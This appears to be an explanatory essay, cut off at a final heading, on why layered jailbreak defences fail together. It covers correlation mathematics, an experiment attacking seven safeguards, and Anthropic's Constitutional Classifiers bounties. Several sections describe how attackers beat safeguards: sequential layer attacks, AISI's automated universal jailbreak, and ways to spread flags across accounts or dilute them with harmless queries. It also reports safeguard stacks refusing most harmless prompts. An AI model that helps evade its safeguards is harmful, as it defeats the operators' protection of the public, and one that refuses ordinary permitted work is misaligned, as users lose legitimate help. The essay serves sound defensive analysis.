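*The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) examined disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The systems involved had elaborate defences, and no single failure was enough to cause the disaster. Reason distinguished between active and latent failures. Active failures are errors and violations with an immediate effect, usually committed by front-line staff such as pilots and control room operators. Latent failures, whose damage may stay hidden for a long time, come mostly from designers, managers and others far from the controls. An accident happens only when several failures combine to open what Reason called a "trajectory of opportunity" through the defences.

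*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces how this idea became a picture. In 1987 the nuclear engineer John Wreathall sketched overlapping planes on a paper napkin in a pub, and Reason added the holes. In a 1997 book Reason reduced the diagram to hazards, defences and losses. He also began using the term "latent conditions" instead of "latent failures", since a decision can create a weakness without being a mistake. Rob Lee, who headed Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, suggested the Swiss cheese image.

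The best-known version of the Swiss cheese model is in *Human error* (Reason, 2000), a short article for doctors. Each slice is a defence, such as an alarm, a surgeon or a procedure. The holes keep opening, closing and moving, and harm usually occurs only when holes in many slices line up for a moment. Active failures open holes that tend to close again soon. Latent conditions create lasting holes, such as an alarm that nobody trusts, and also provoke active failures, for instance through understaffing.

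Reason compared active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming even as people swat them one at a time, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed. He had already argued in 1990 that focusing on preventing particular unsafe acts from recurring is futile, because most are unforeseeable. Blocking jailbreaks one at a time has the same weakness, while a fix that blocks a whole family of attacks is like draining a swamp.

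The safety researcher Nancy Leveson objected that the Swiss cheese model assumes that the barriers are independent and that whether their holes line up is partly random. Sidney Dekker argued that such assumptions encourage people to check each component and neglect the whole system. Others complained that the model doesn't explain how to find the holes in a real organisation. Reason himself conceded that no experiment could refute the model, but said he had never meant it to be scientific in that sense.

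Larouzee and Le Coze reply that the critics looked only at the simplified picture of 2000. A 1993 diagram already included a separate path through which managers' decisions directly weaken the defences. A cut in the maintenance budget, for example, could open holes in several slices at once. Leveson's objection therefore seems fair as a criticism of the simplified picture, but less fair as a criticism of Reason's fuller account.

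### Searching for the alignment

Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, notes that the model draws attention to "randomness, as opposed to deliberate action". The risk of an accident depends on how often the holes happen to line up, but an attack can succeed if they line up anywhere the attacker can find with the resources available.

Suppose three slices each have holes over 1% of their area, in unrelated places. A random hazard passes through all three once in a million times, which may be rare enough to ignore. But an attacker who can make a million attempts will probably get through, even without learning from the failures.

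An attacker who learns from failures may need far fewer attempts than one who doesn't. A lock with three dials of 100 positions has a million combinations, but a thief who can tell when each dial is right needs at most 300 tries. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) raised the attack success rate against a layered AI defence from 0% to 71% by attacking its layers in sequence. A developer can make this harder by giving the same refusal whichever layer blocked the request, so that the attacker learns less from each failure. This helps less against an attacker who has practised on a similar system.

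### What correlation does to two layers

People usually justify layering by multiplying the chances that an attack passes each layer, which is correct only if the layers fail independently. For example, an attack with a 10% chance of passing each of two independent layers has a 10% × 10% = 1% chance of passing both. When failures are correlated, the safeguards fail on the same attack more often than independence would predict, so the chance of passing both is above 1%.

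Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula. If an attack passes one layer with chance p₁ and the other with chance p₂, it passes both with chance

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

ρ is the correlation between the two failures. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the layers always fail together. The square root is the product of the two standard deviations, since a variable that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)).

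If each of two layers has a probability p = 0.1 of letting an attack through, and their failures have a correlation of ρ = 0.6, the chance that an attack passes both is p² + ρp(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064, or 6.4%. That is more than six times the 1% chance for independent layers.

| Chance of passing each layer | Both, if independent | Both, if ρ = 0.1 | Both, if ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
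| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.60% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.010% | 0.060% |

Correlation matters more as the layers get stronger. In the last row, even a correlation of 0.1 makes joint failure about a hundred times as likely as independence would. The reason is easier to see if both layers have the same p. Of the attacks that pass one layer, the share that also pass the other is then

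ρ + p(1 − ρ)

This share never falls below ρ, however small p becomes. At ρ = 0.1, a second layer as good as the first can stop at most 90% of the attacks that reach it, even if each layer alone stops 99.9% of attacks.

Two layers can be correlated without sharing any mechanism. Suppose that 5 of every 32 harmful requests are easy, and that an attack on an easy request has a 64% chance of passing each layer. Attacks on the other requests never pass. Each layer then has an overall failure rate of 10%, and 6.4% of attacks pass both, so ρ is 0.6. All of this correlation comes from mixing easy requests with hard ones, because for any particular request, whether an attack passes one layer has no effect on its chance of passing the other.

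Correlation can also be negative. With p = 0.1 for each of two layers, a ρ of about −0.11 would mean that no attack passed both. Designers would like safeguards with such complementary weaknesses, but safeguards that look different may not have them.

### Twenty-seven programs with shared mistakes

Software engineers tested the assumption of independence in the 1980s. Some hoped to make critical systems reliable by having separate teams write the same program, running all the versions together and taking the majority answer. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports a large test of the assumption. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases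 before Knight and Leveson accepted it.

They then ran all the versions on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the inputs. Their individual failure rates imply about 126 such inputs if failures were independent. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs.

About half of the faults affected more than one program. Some programmers forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is untrue when a computer rounds numbers. Pairs from different universities also shared failures, so a common teacher doesn't fully explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that parts of the problem might be harder, which would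 produce correlation in the same way as the easy requests above.

Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. The original paper covers one fairly small program and claims only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the multiplication predicts, not that they are useless.

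Littlewood and Strigini extended this work to security in 2004. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, they treated the adversary as the common cause that can make redundant components fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed add that the mathematics of shared software failures assumes a fixed distribution of inputs, even if it is unknown. An attacker can look for weaknesses the layers share and send only inputs that exploit them, so ρ may change with the attacker.

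### Seven safeguards, tested one at a time

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested safeguards on two freely available language models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, in an experiment released in August 2026. They focused on Vicuna, which has weaker safety training. They used 100 harmful requests, adjusted each attack to the safeguard it faced, and repeated the main experiments three times.

One attack was an automated search that evaluated about 720 candidate prompts per request. The other used a language model to rewrite its own prompts and evaluated about 24 per request. Each safeguard was also tested on 100 harmless prompts, written as counterparts to the harmful ones, to count how many went unanswered. The table shows the results for Vicuna with one safeguard at a time.

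| Safeguard | How it works | Search attack succeeded | Rewriting attack succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks odd-looking text without using a model | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads the model's internal activity halfway through | 73% | 21% | 26% |
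| Early-layer probe | Reads the internal activity near the start | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Gives the model a standing instruction that favours refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Alters copies of the prompt and follows the majority response | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard classifier | Judges prompts and responses with a separate model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

Only the guard classifier gave much protection against the search attack. The aggregator helped a little, and the other five made no difference that the experiment could detect. Some of them look useful in easier tests. The middle-layer probe blocked 89% of the harmful requests in their plain form, but none of the prompts the search produced. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt from an older attack that adds the same string to each request, but none from the search.

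The guard let through 19% of the rewriting attacks, although these used about a thirtieth of the search budget. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore stress that the 3% figure is specific to one attack. Since 78% of the rewriting attacks failed with no safeguard, the 81% that failed with the guard are weak evidence for their claim that it is not useless.

Letting the attacker use both attacks is a fairer test of the guard. The counts imply that at least one attack succeeded in 76% of cases on the unprotected model and in 21% with the guard. The guard therefore removed most of the risk from such an attacker, but left about seven times as much as a test with the search attack alone would have suggested. The refusal-priming prompt did well only against the rewriting attack, and an attacker with both attacks would have succeeded as often as with no safeguard in place.

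### Whether the safeguards fail together

Researchers can measure three different things to find out whether two safeguards share weaknesses, and Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that earlier work confused the three.

Testers can attack each safeguard separately and compare the requests on which each one fails, or they can send the same prompts to both and see whether the same ones pass. These two measurements can disagree completely. If one wording of a forbidden question passes safeguard A and another wording passes safeguard B, the question is a shared weakness by the first measurement, but each safeguard might still block the wording that passes the other. Only the second measurement fits the two-layer formula. Testers can also attack the assembled stack. The result of that test is what a developer most needs to know, and the other two measurements don't determine it.

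#### Separate attacks

An attack that is run twice tends to succeed on the same requests both times, whatever the safeguards are. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the search attack three times against Vicuna with no safeguard in place, and the correlation between runs averaged 0.62. When they attacked the safeguards separately, the pairs without the guard had similar correlations, between 0.49 and 0.65, so these correlations alone are not strong evidence that the safeguards share a flaw.

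None of the 21 pairs of safeguards was distinguishable from this control. Five were slightly above it, by 0.026 at most, while a typical 95% interval for a pair was 0.34 wide. The rewriting attack gave the same result, with a lower control of about 0.30. The six pairs that included the guard had very low correlations under the search attack because the guard blocked nearly everything and left few failures to compare.

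The experiment gave no reason to blame any particular pairing, but a correlation near 0.6 is far from the zero expected of independent safeguards. Much of the correlation appears to come from some requests being easier than others. Among the pairs without the guard, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171 after adjusting for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model.

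The control needed all three runs. On Llama-2, the correlation between two runs was 0.504, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it. Including the third run lowered the average correlation to 0.304, and eight pairs exceeded that. The attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests to Llama-2, so a few changes between runs could shift the correlation a lot.

#### The same prompts

Alotaibi and Ahmed also gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts, so the outcome in both cases was whatever the unprotected model did, rather than the result of a shared blind spot. The token-anomaly statistic and the middle-layer probe changed the outcome for only 7 and 30 prompts, respectively, while the guard blocked 786.

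The settings of these mechanisms were probably too lenient to affect this attack, though a developer who saw only the pairwise correlations might conclude that the mechanisms were too similar. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set every adjustable safeguard to block 1% of ordinary instructions. They recommend testing the unprotected model on the same prompts, which makes it obvious when a safeguard does nothing.

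### The assembled stack

With all seven safeguards in place, the search attack succeeded on 2% of requests against Vicuna, compared with 3% for the guard alone. The experiment was too small to distinguish these rates. Because the guard provided nearly all of the protection, Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the other six safeguards together, as well as four pairs. They compared each result with a prediction, the share of requests on which the attack had beaten every safeguard in the combination when each was tested separately.

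| Stack on Vicuna | Attack success measured | Predicted from separate tests | Strongest safeguard alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly statistic and aggregator | 66% | 59% | 65% |

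None of the pairs did better than its stronger safeguard alone. The six together did somewhat better, cutting attack success from 65% to 57%, but the predicted rate was 47%. Multiplying the six separate success rates would have given about 14%, which is far too low, partly because Vicuna resists some attacks without any safeguard and the multiplication counts this resistance six times.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to safeguards interacting with each other. Chance could produce much of it. An attack that usually works on a request may fail in one of the separate tests through bad luck, and the prediction then treats that request as safe. Two runs against the unprotected model, each with 74% success and a correlation of 0.62, show how large the effect can be. The two-layer formula gives the share of requests on which both succeed:

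0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.667

The prediction would be 67% when the true rate is 74%, even though there are no safeguards to interact. This seven-point gap is similar to the gaps of 7 to 9 points for the four pairs. Whatever the cause, combining separate tests made every stack in the table look safer than it was, except the full one, where the difference was too small to measure. A developer therefore has to test the assembled stack by attacking it.

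#### Harmless prompts

The evidence for interaction is much stronger on harmless prompts. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the safeguards one at a time, 60 of the 100 prompts were refused by at least one safeguard, so they predicted that the stack would refuse 60%. It refused 83%. No safeguard had refused the extra 23 prompts on its own. The gap was identical in all three repetitions and no attack search was involved, so luck is a poor explanation. Two of the safeguards change how the model generates its response, and the probes are then applied to a model that is already behaving differently.

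If the safeguards had refused harmless prompts independently, the single tests would have implied a refusal rate of 81% instead of 60%. Overlap helps here because safeguards that refuse the same harmless prompts annoy fewer users in total. A safeguard unlike the others may catch attacks they miss, but it may also refuse harmless prompts they would answer. In this stack, interactions between the safeguards added more refusals than overlap prevented.

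The guard alone refused 26% of the harmless prompts. Adding the other six layers raised this to 83% without measurably improving protection against the search attack. The full stack also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts in a separate collection.

Reason warned in 1990 that elaborate defences make a system opaque to the people who run it. The seven-layer stack is an example. Someone who saw only its 2% attack success rate could not tell that five of the layers had no detectable effect on the attack when tested alone, or that the result depended almost entirely on the guard.

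On Llama-2, all 300 attempts against the full stack failed. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the success rate, and this bound applies only to the same attack. The stack also refused all 500 harmless prompts, so its safety in these tests came largely from refusing everything. The unprotected model had already refused half of one set of harmless prompts and 88% of the other.

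### How far the measurement goes

The two models are small, with about 7 billion parameters each, and date from 2023. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the seven layers in only one order and warn that another order would be a different system. They used single requests, not conversations, and an automated grader judged most of the results. When a person relabelled the doubtful cases, the attack success rates rose by up to 6 points, but no pair stood out from the control. The exact percentages are unlikely to hold for a production system such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which has faced paid attackers.

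Even with newer models, testers could measure the correlation between safeguards' failures only if the safeguards failed reasonably often, but correlation distorts the multiplied failure rate most when failures are rare. If two layers each let through 0.1% of attacks, independence predicts one joint failure in a million. By the rule of three, testers would need about three million attempts without a joint failure to confirm a rate that low. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independent software failures when the required reliability is extremely high. A developer who multiplies two small failure rates is usually relying on an untested assumption of independence.

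### What another layer still adds

Correlation reduces the benefit of another layer without necessarily removing it. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, a second safeguard helps whenever it blocks anything that the first lets through. In the example with p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.6, the second safeguard lowers an attacker's chance of success from 10% to 6.4%. If attempts are independent, the attacker needs 11 of them for an even chance of success, compared with 7 against one safeguard and 69 against two independent ones.

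Different safeguards can also cover different attacks. In tests on Vicuna, the guard worked well against the search attack but poorly against rewriting, while the refusal-priming prompt showed the opposite pattern. A developer who does not know which attack to expect has some reason to use both, though the priming prompt on its own led to refusals of 39% of harmless prompts.

Layers can also detect and delay an attacker. Reason's 1990 account included defences that help people notice an error and recover from it. An attacker who has to make more attempts gives the operator more chances to notice. If the operator suspends an account after five blocked attempts, an attacker facing one layer that lets through 10% of attacks has a 41% chance of succeeding before the suspension. Adding a second layer that also lets through 10% lowers this to 28% if the two layers' failures have a correlation of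 0.6, and to 5% if they are independent.

A layer that only raises an alarm can also be useful, since it doesn't refuse harmless prompts. The operator still has to investigate false alarms, and an attack that every layer misses raises no alarm. Detection is therefore more valuable against attackers who fail several times first than against someone who arrives with a working attack.

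## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers under paid attack

One classifier provided nearly all the protection in the seven-layer stack. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the same kind of safeguard on its commercial products and has offered hundreds of people money to break it. Its Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop universal jailbreaks that would extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The published counts show that participants needed a great many queries to find serious vulnerabilities. But the counts are too small to show how much each redesign helped, and attackers with more skill or automation have broken versions that held up well against the participants.

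### The 2025 system

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the system. The developers start with a "constitution", a list of rules for what to permit and what to block. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, permit explaining high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes examples of permitted and blocked requests and responses. The developers vary these examples by translating them, rewording them and imitating known jailbreaks, then train the classifiers on them, along with ordinary harmless requests. To cover a new danger, they can add rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

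An input classifier reads the user's prompt, and an output classifier reads the response as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates the chance that the complete response will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the response. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also more harmless answers.

Anthropic tested a prototype through a bug bounty on HackerOne, offering to pay outsiders who reported flaws. It invited 405 people, and about 183 actively participated. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on it (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). Participants received ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer them all. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Participants submitted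 113 reports, none with qualifying answers to all ten questions.

The prototype achieved this while refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a commercial product. No participant got passing answers to all ten questions, but every question had a passing answer in at least four reports, so a group that shared its jailbreaks could have passed all ten. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because participants found ways to satisfy the automated grader without getting much dangerous detail.

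One report initially looked like a universal jailbreak, but it depended on a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the response. Sharma and colleagues therefore did not count it against the classifiers. An attacker would have no reason to make that distinction, so the count of zero is a better measure of the classifiers than of the system as Anthropic had installed it.

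Partial success may still leave an attacker far from a weapon. Sharma and colleagues describe, only as an illustration, a multi-step process in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If less detailed answers were worthless, the chance of getting through ten steps would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't retry a step or use anyone else's jailbreak.

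A revised version was practical to deploy. It refused 0.38 percentage points more of the production traffic than an unguarded model did and required 23.7% more computation. It cut the success rate of a collection of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but this was a static test, which has the weaknesses already described.

The public could also attack a guarded model for a week in February 2025. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 people got past at least one of eight questions about chemical weapons, which took them about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following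 the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have repaired them.

The results don't establish that robustness declined between the earlier bounty, which produced no universal jailbreaks, and the demonstration, which produced one. By the rule of three, no successes in 4,720 hours is compatible with a true rate as high as about one every 1,600 hours, which is higher than the demonstration's rate of one in 3,700.

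### The January 2026 redesign

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, traced many of the remaining weaknesses to the fact that each of the two classifiers saw only part of the conversation, so attackers could make the prompt and the response look harmless separately. Some of these attacks also made the model less competent. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74% correctly without an attack, but only 32% under one attack and 49% under another. This loss of ability lowers both the jailbreak's success rate and the expected harm H, though Cunningham and colleagues warn that other attacks may preserve more of the model's ability.

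Anthropic's first remedy was an exchange classifier, which evaluates each response together with its prompt. It used 50% more compute than the pair of classifiers it replaced.

To reduce compute, Anthropic added a first stage that checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to refuse. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything itself. It used about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic. Together, the two stages therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the larger classifier on every exchange. A newer classifier model and other savings reduced the total to less than a fifth of the compute used by the exchange classifier.

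The final version replaces the lightweight classifier with a linear probe. As a language model generates text, it computes many numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. During training, the developers averaged this score over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not dominate it. The probe needs almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues report that, for one mid-sized open model, the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

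When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe and the classifier worked better than using either alone on a fixed collection of about 7,000 attack exchanges. The probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe and the classifier probably have fewer failures in common than two classifiers do.

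An attack can succeed by evading the probe alone, so this arrangement is not a layered defence in the full sense. If the probe doesn't escalate an exchange, the classifier never runs on it and the combined score is never used. The final system therefore can't catch more attacks than the probe escalates. Anthropic set the probe's threshold low to allow for this. The probe escalated about 5.5% of production traffic and the system refused 0.05%, or roughly one in every 110 escalated exchanges.

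### Vulnerabilities per thousand queries

Cunningham and colleagues ran a bounty on each version, with top rewards between $25,000 and $35,000. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single attack got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The last column of the table is a separate calculation based on their counts.

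| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per thousand queries | 95% Poisson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The intervals assume that discoveries follow a Poisson process, occurring independently at a constant average rate. For the first row, an expected number of 6.9 would give a 2.5% chance of 13 or more discoveries, and an expected number of 22.2 would give a 2.5% chance of 13 or fewer. Dividing both numbers by 695 gives the interval per thousand queries.

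Anthropic states in its account of the redesign that the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half. The observed rate fell by 53%, but the intervals for the first two versions have the same upper end. If the true rates of these versions were equal, the exchange classifier would still account for two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. The same calculation for the first and final versions gives about 15%, so chance could plausibly explain that difference too.

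Pooling the three later versions gives somewhat better evidence. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a split at least this favourable to them would occur about 4.5% of the time if nothing had improved. The exchange design probably helps, but how much it helps and which of the three versions is best can't be determined from these counts. To have an 80% chance of confirming that a redesign had halved the original rate, testers would need about 2.6 million queries on the original and as many on the redesign.

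The bounties also differed in ways that a Poisson interval doesn't account for. The classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the first test, Claude Opus 4 in the next two and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the last. Before testing the two-stage version, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, paid more for universal jailbreaks and gave participants sample questions with their grading criteria. Changes like these may have made the later versions look weaker than they were. Somebody who finds one flaw may also quickly find related ones, and if discoveries cluster in this way, the true uncertainty is wider than the intervals.

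The other measurements show what the redesign cost and saved.

| Version | Reported hours to discovery | Production traffic refused | Computing cost, first version = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 27 on average, for four universal jailbreaks | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 100, for one universal jailbreak | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 33 on average, for high-risk vulnerabilities | 0.036% | 27.8 |
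| Final version with probe | 30, for one high-risk vulnerability | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The hours are hard to compare because they refer to universal jailbreaks in the first two rows and to the broader category in the last two. They also leave out everyone who searched for a long time and found nothing.

The saving in computing is much clearer. The final version uses less than a twentieth as much computing as the first and adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run a large Claude model. The size of the drop in refusals depends on the starting point. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the original 2025 work to 0.05%. Compared with the first version in the table, which Anthropic had already improved, the drop is about a third, and the two middle versions had slightly lower refusal rates than the final one.

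### What the discovery rate says about an attacker

A discovery rate of 0.005 per thousand queries measures how often attackers find a jailbreak, which is different from how often attacks succeed. Once someone has found a good jailbreak, it may work on most later queries. The rate can therefore bound the chance of finding a jailbreak within a given attacker budget, but it provides little information about what happens afterwards.

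If every query in the final test had the same chance of producing a discovery, an attacker with 1,000 queries would have about a 0.5% chance of finding a high-risk vulnerability at the measured rate, or 2.8% at the upper end of the interval. With 198,000 queries, the chance would be 63% at the measured rate and over 99% at the upper end.

Those figures suit an attacker who resembles the average participant. The final test took about 1,736 hours in total, but the person who found its one vulnerability reported spending only 30. At the test's average pace of 114 queries an hour, that is about 3,400 queries, which would have a 1.7% chance of success under the constant-rate calculation. A developer worried about the most capable participant should therefore plan for thousands of queries rather than the hundreds of thousands implied by the average.

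Anthropic selected participants for its first bounty partly on experience and ethical judgement, and they worked for prizes, so they were not a random sample of attackers. Many criminals would be less skilled at jailbreaking, so the measured rate would overstate what they could do. A government or an organised group could have more expertise and spend far more than the prize was worth. Sharma and colleagues add that the payment rules gave participants little reason to improve an answer once it had passed the grader's 50% mark.

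### Attackers outside the bounty

The two-stage version shows how much this selection can matter. No participant in its bounty found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. An abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* on the conference website calls the same version "production-grade" and cites the absence of a universal jailbreak in more than 560,000 queries. That claim is accurate for the bounty, but a reader could easily take it to apply to all attackers.

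Government testers had already found universal jailbreaks in earlier versions. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported vulnerabilities before and after deployment. Anthropic gave them documentation, unprotected models to practise on and the classifiers' scores, whereas an ordinary attacker usually learns only whether the system blocked a request. Their results therefore show what a well-informed attacker can do. After one of the universal jailbreaks, Anthropic restructured the safeguards to address the whole class of weakness instead of patching the single exploit.

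In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated search had found a universal jailbreak for the earlier Constitutional Classifiers. The search used about $330 and 660,000 queries, and ran on accounts exempt from bans.

The number of queries is close to the 695,000 in the first bounty of the 2026 tests, but the $330 price is about 1% of the top prize. That price excludes months of research. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the work even with AISI's help, and AISI withheld some of the details. Constitutional Classifiers are also designed mainly to stop less skilled people, who would struggle to build such a tool. Anyone who already had the tool could easily afford to run it, but would find it harder to send 660,000 queries without Anthropic noticing.

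### How many flags an attacker can afford

Each time a classifier blocks a request, the attacker learns something, but so does the operator. If Q is the number of queries a search needs, f the share that the classifier flags and k the number of flags after which the operator bans an account, the attacker needs about

Q × f / k accounts

The table assumes the classifier flags half of the queries. The first row covers the 30-hour search by one person at the average pace of the final bounty, and the second covers a search as large as AISI's automated one.

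| Search | Flags | Accounts if banned after 1,000 flags | After 100 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 queries | 1,700 | 2 | 17 | 170 |
| 660,000 queries | 330,000 | 330 | 3,300 | 33,000 |

A ban after 100 flags would be a nuisance for the person working by hand but a serious expense for the automated search. If each new account cost $5, the search would need $16,500 for accounts, fifty times the price of its queries. An attacker who could open accounts for free would lose only time, so the strength of the bound depends on how well the operator controls new accounts.

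A strict limit can also affect innocent users. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 10,000 harmless requests can expect five flags. If flags were independent, that person would have about a 3% chance of reaching ten and almost no chance of reaching twenty. But false alarms are concentrated among certain users. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions. A chemist with a 2% refusal rate could expect twenty flags in 1,000 requests. An operator therefore needs to review such accounts before closing them.

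An operator could also use the share of flagged requests to select accounts for review. To count the queries in their bounties, Cunningham and colleagues included only users with more than 5% of their requests refused, which is a hundred times the final version's refusal rate in production. An attacker can stay within a similar cutoff by sending at least 19 harmless requests for every flagged one. An attacker who drew 330,000 flags would need to send 6.6 million queries in total, which would cost about $3,300 at the price AISI paid. The operator would therefore need to limit the total number of flags as well as their share.

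Operators still need batch-level monitoring in addition to limits on single accounts. AISI also recommends it, and argues that better classifiers alone may not be enough against this kind of search. If the operator can recognise that 3,300 accounts are sending variations on the same requests, it can count their flags together and ban them all after the first 100. The attacker would then get about 200 queries instead of 660,000. The operator can also examine exchanges that the probe scored as suspicious but the system didn't refuse, which is information the attacker doesn't have.

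Published evidence on how well such monitoring works is still thin. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a monitor that detects changes in the scores a classifier assigns to a stream of traffic. In tests on two other classifiers, real jailbreak prompts began to appear at a point not given to the monitor in advance. It detected the change in 17 of 20 cases (95% interval for the detection rate: 64% to 95%), after 32.6 steps on average. That is very few steps compared with a search of thousands of queries. But the tests did not include attackers trying to stay hidden, who could send the prompts slowly or mix them with a lot of harmless traffic. Even a good monitor would limit only the search for a jailbreak and would not prevent the use of a finished one copied from someone else.

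### Later versions and tests

Anthropic still uses these safeguards. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that all its recent frontier models have classifiers that block harmful chemical and biological use. Anthropic deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections against such misuse as Claude Opus 5. Fable 5 also has new classifiers for other subjects, including cybersecurity. After internal and external red teaming, Anthropic concludes in the system card that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That judgment covers different classifiers and different attackers, so it can't narrow the intervals for the weapons classifiers.

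Refusal rates have also changed between models. Anthropic says it gave Fable 5 a larger "safety margin" than earlier models, so the cybersecurity classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator thezvi reports that classifiers interrupted 42% of Fable 5's work on one benchmark but only 5% of Opus 5's, and sees little change in the measures of robustness. If that holds up against adaptive attackers, much of the larger margin added little protection. However, a test of this kind could miss a small difference in resistance, as the bounties did.

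Anthropic also searches its own traffic for attacks that succeeded. When a researcher claimed in June 2026 to have jailbroken Fable 5, the company disputed the claim and said a review of recent usage had found no evidence of successful circumvention, Kovacs reported in *SecurityWeek*. Unlike a bounty, such a review covers real attackers, but it can miss a jailbreak that evades both the classifiers and the reviewers' tools.

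Outside experts can help with this, since they broke a version that had survived 569,000 bounty queries without a universal jailbreak. But they need the developer's consent to get access. In September 2026, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that AISI had not received Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although it had been able to test Mythos 5.

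## Guarantees for every attack within a stated limit

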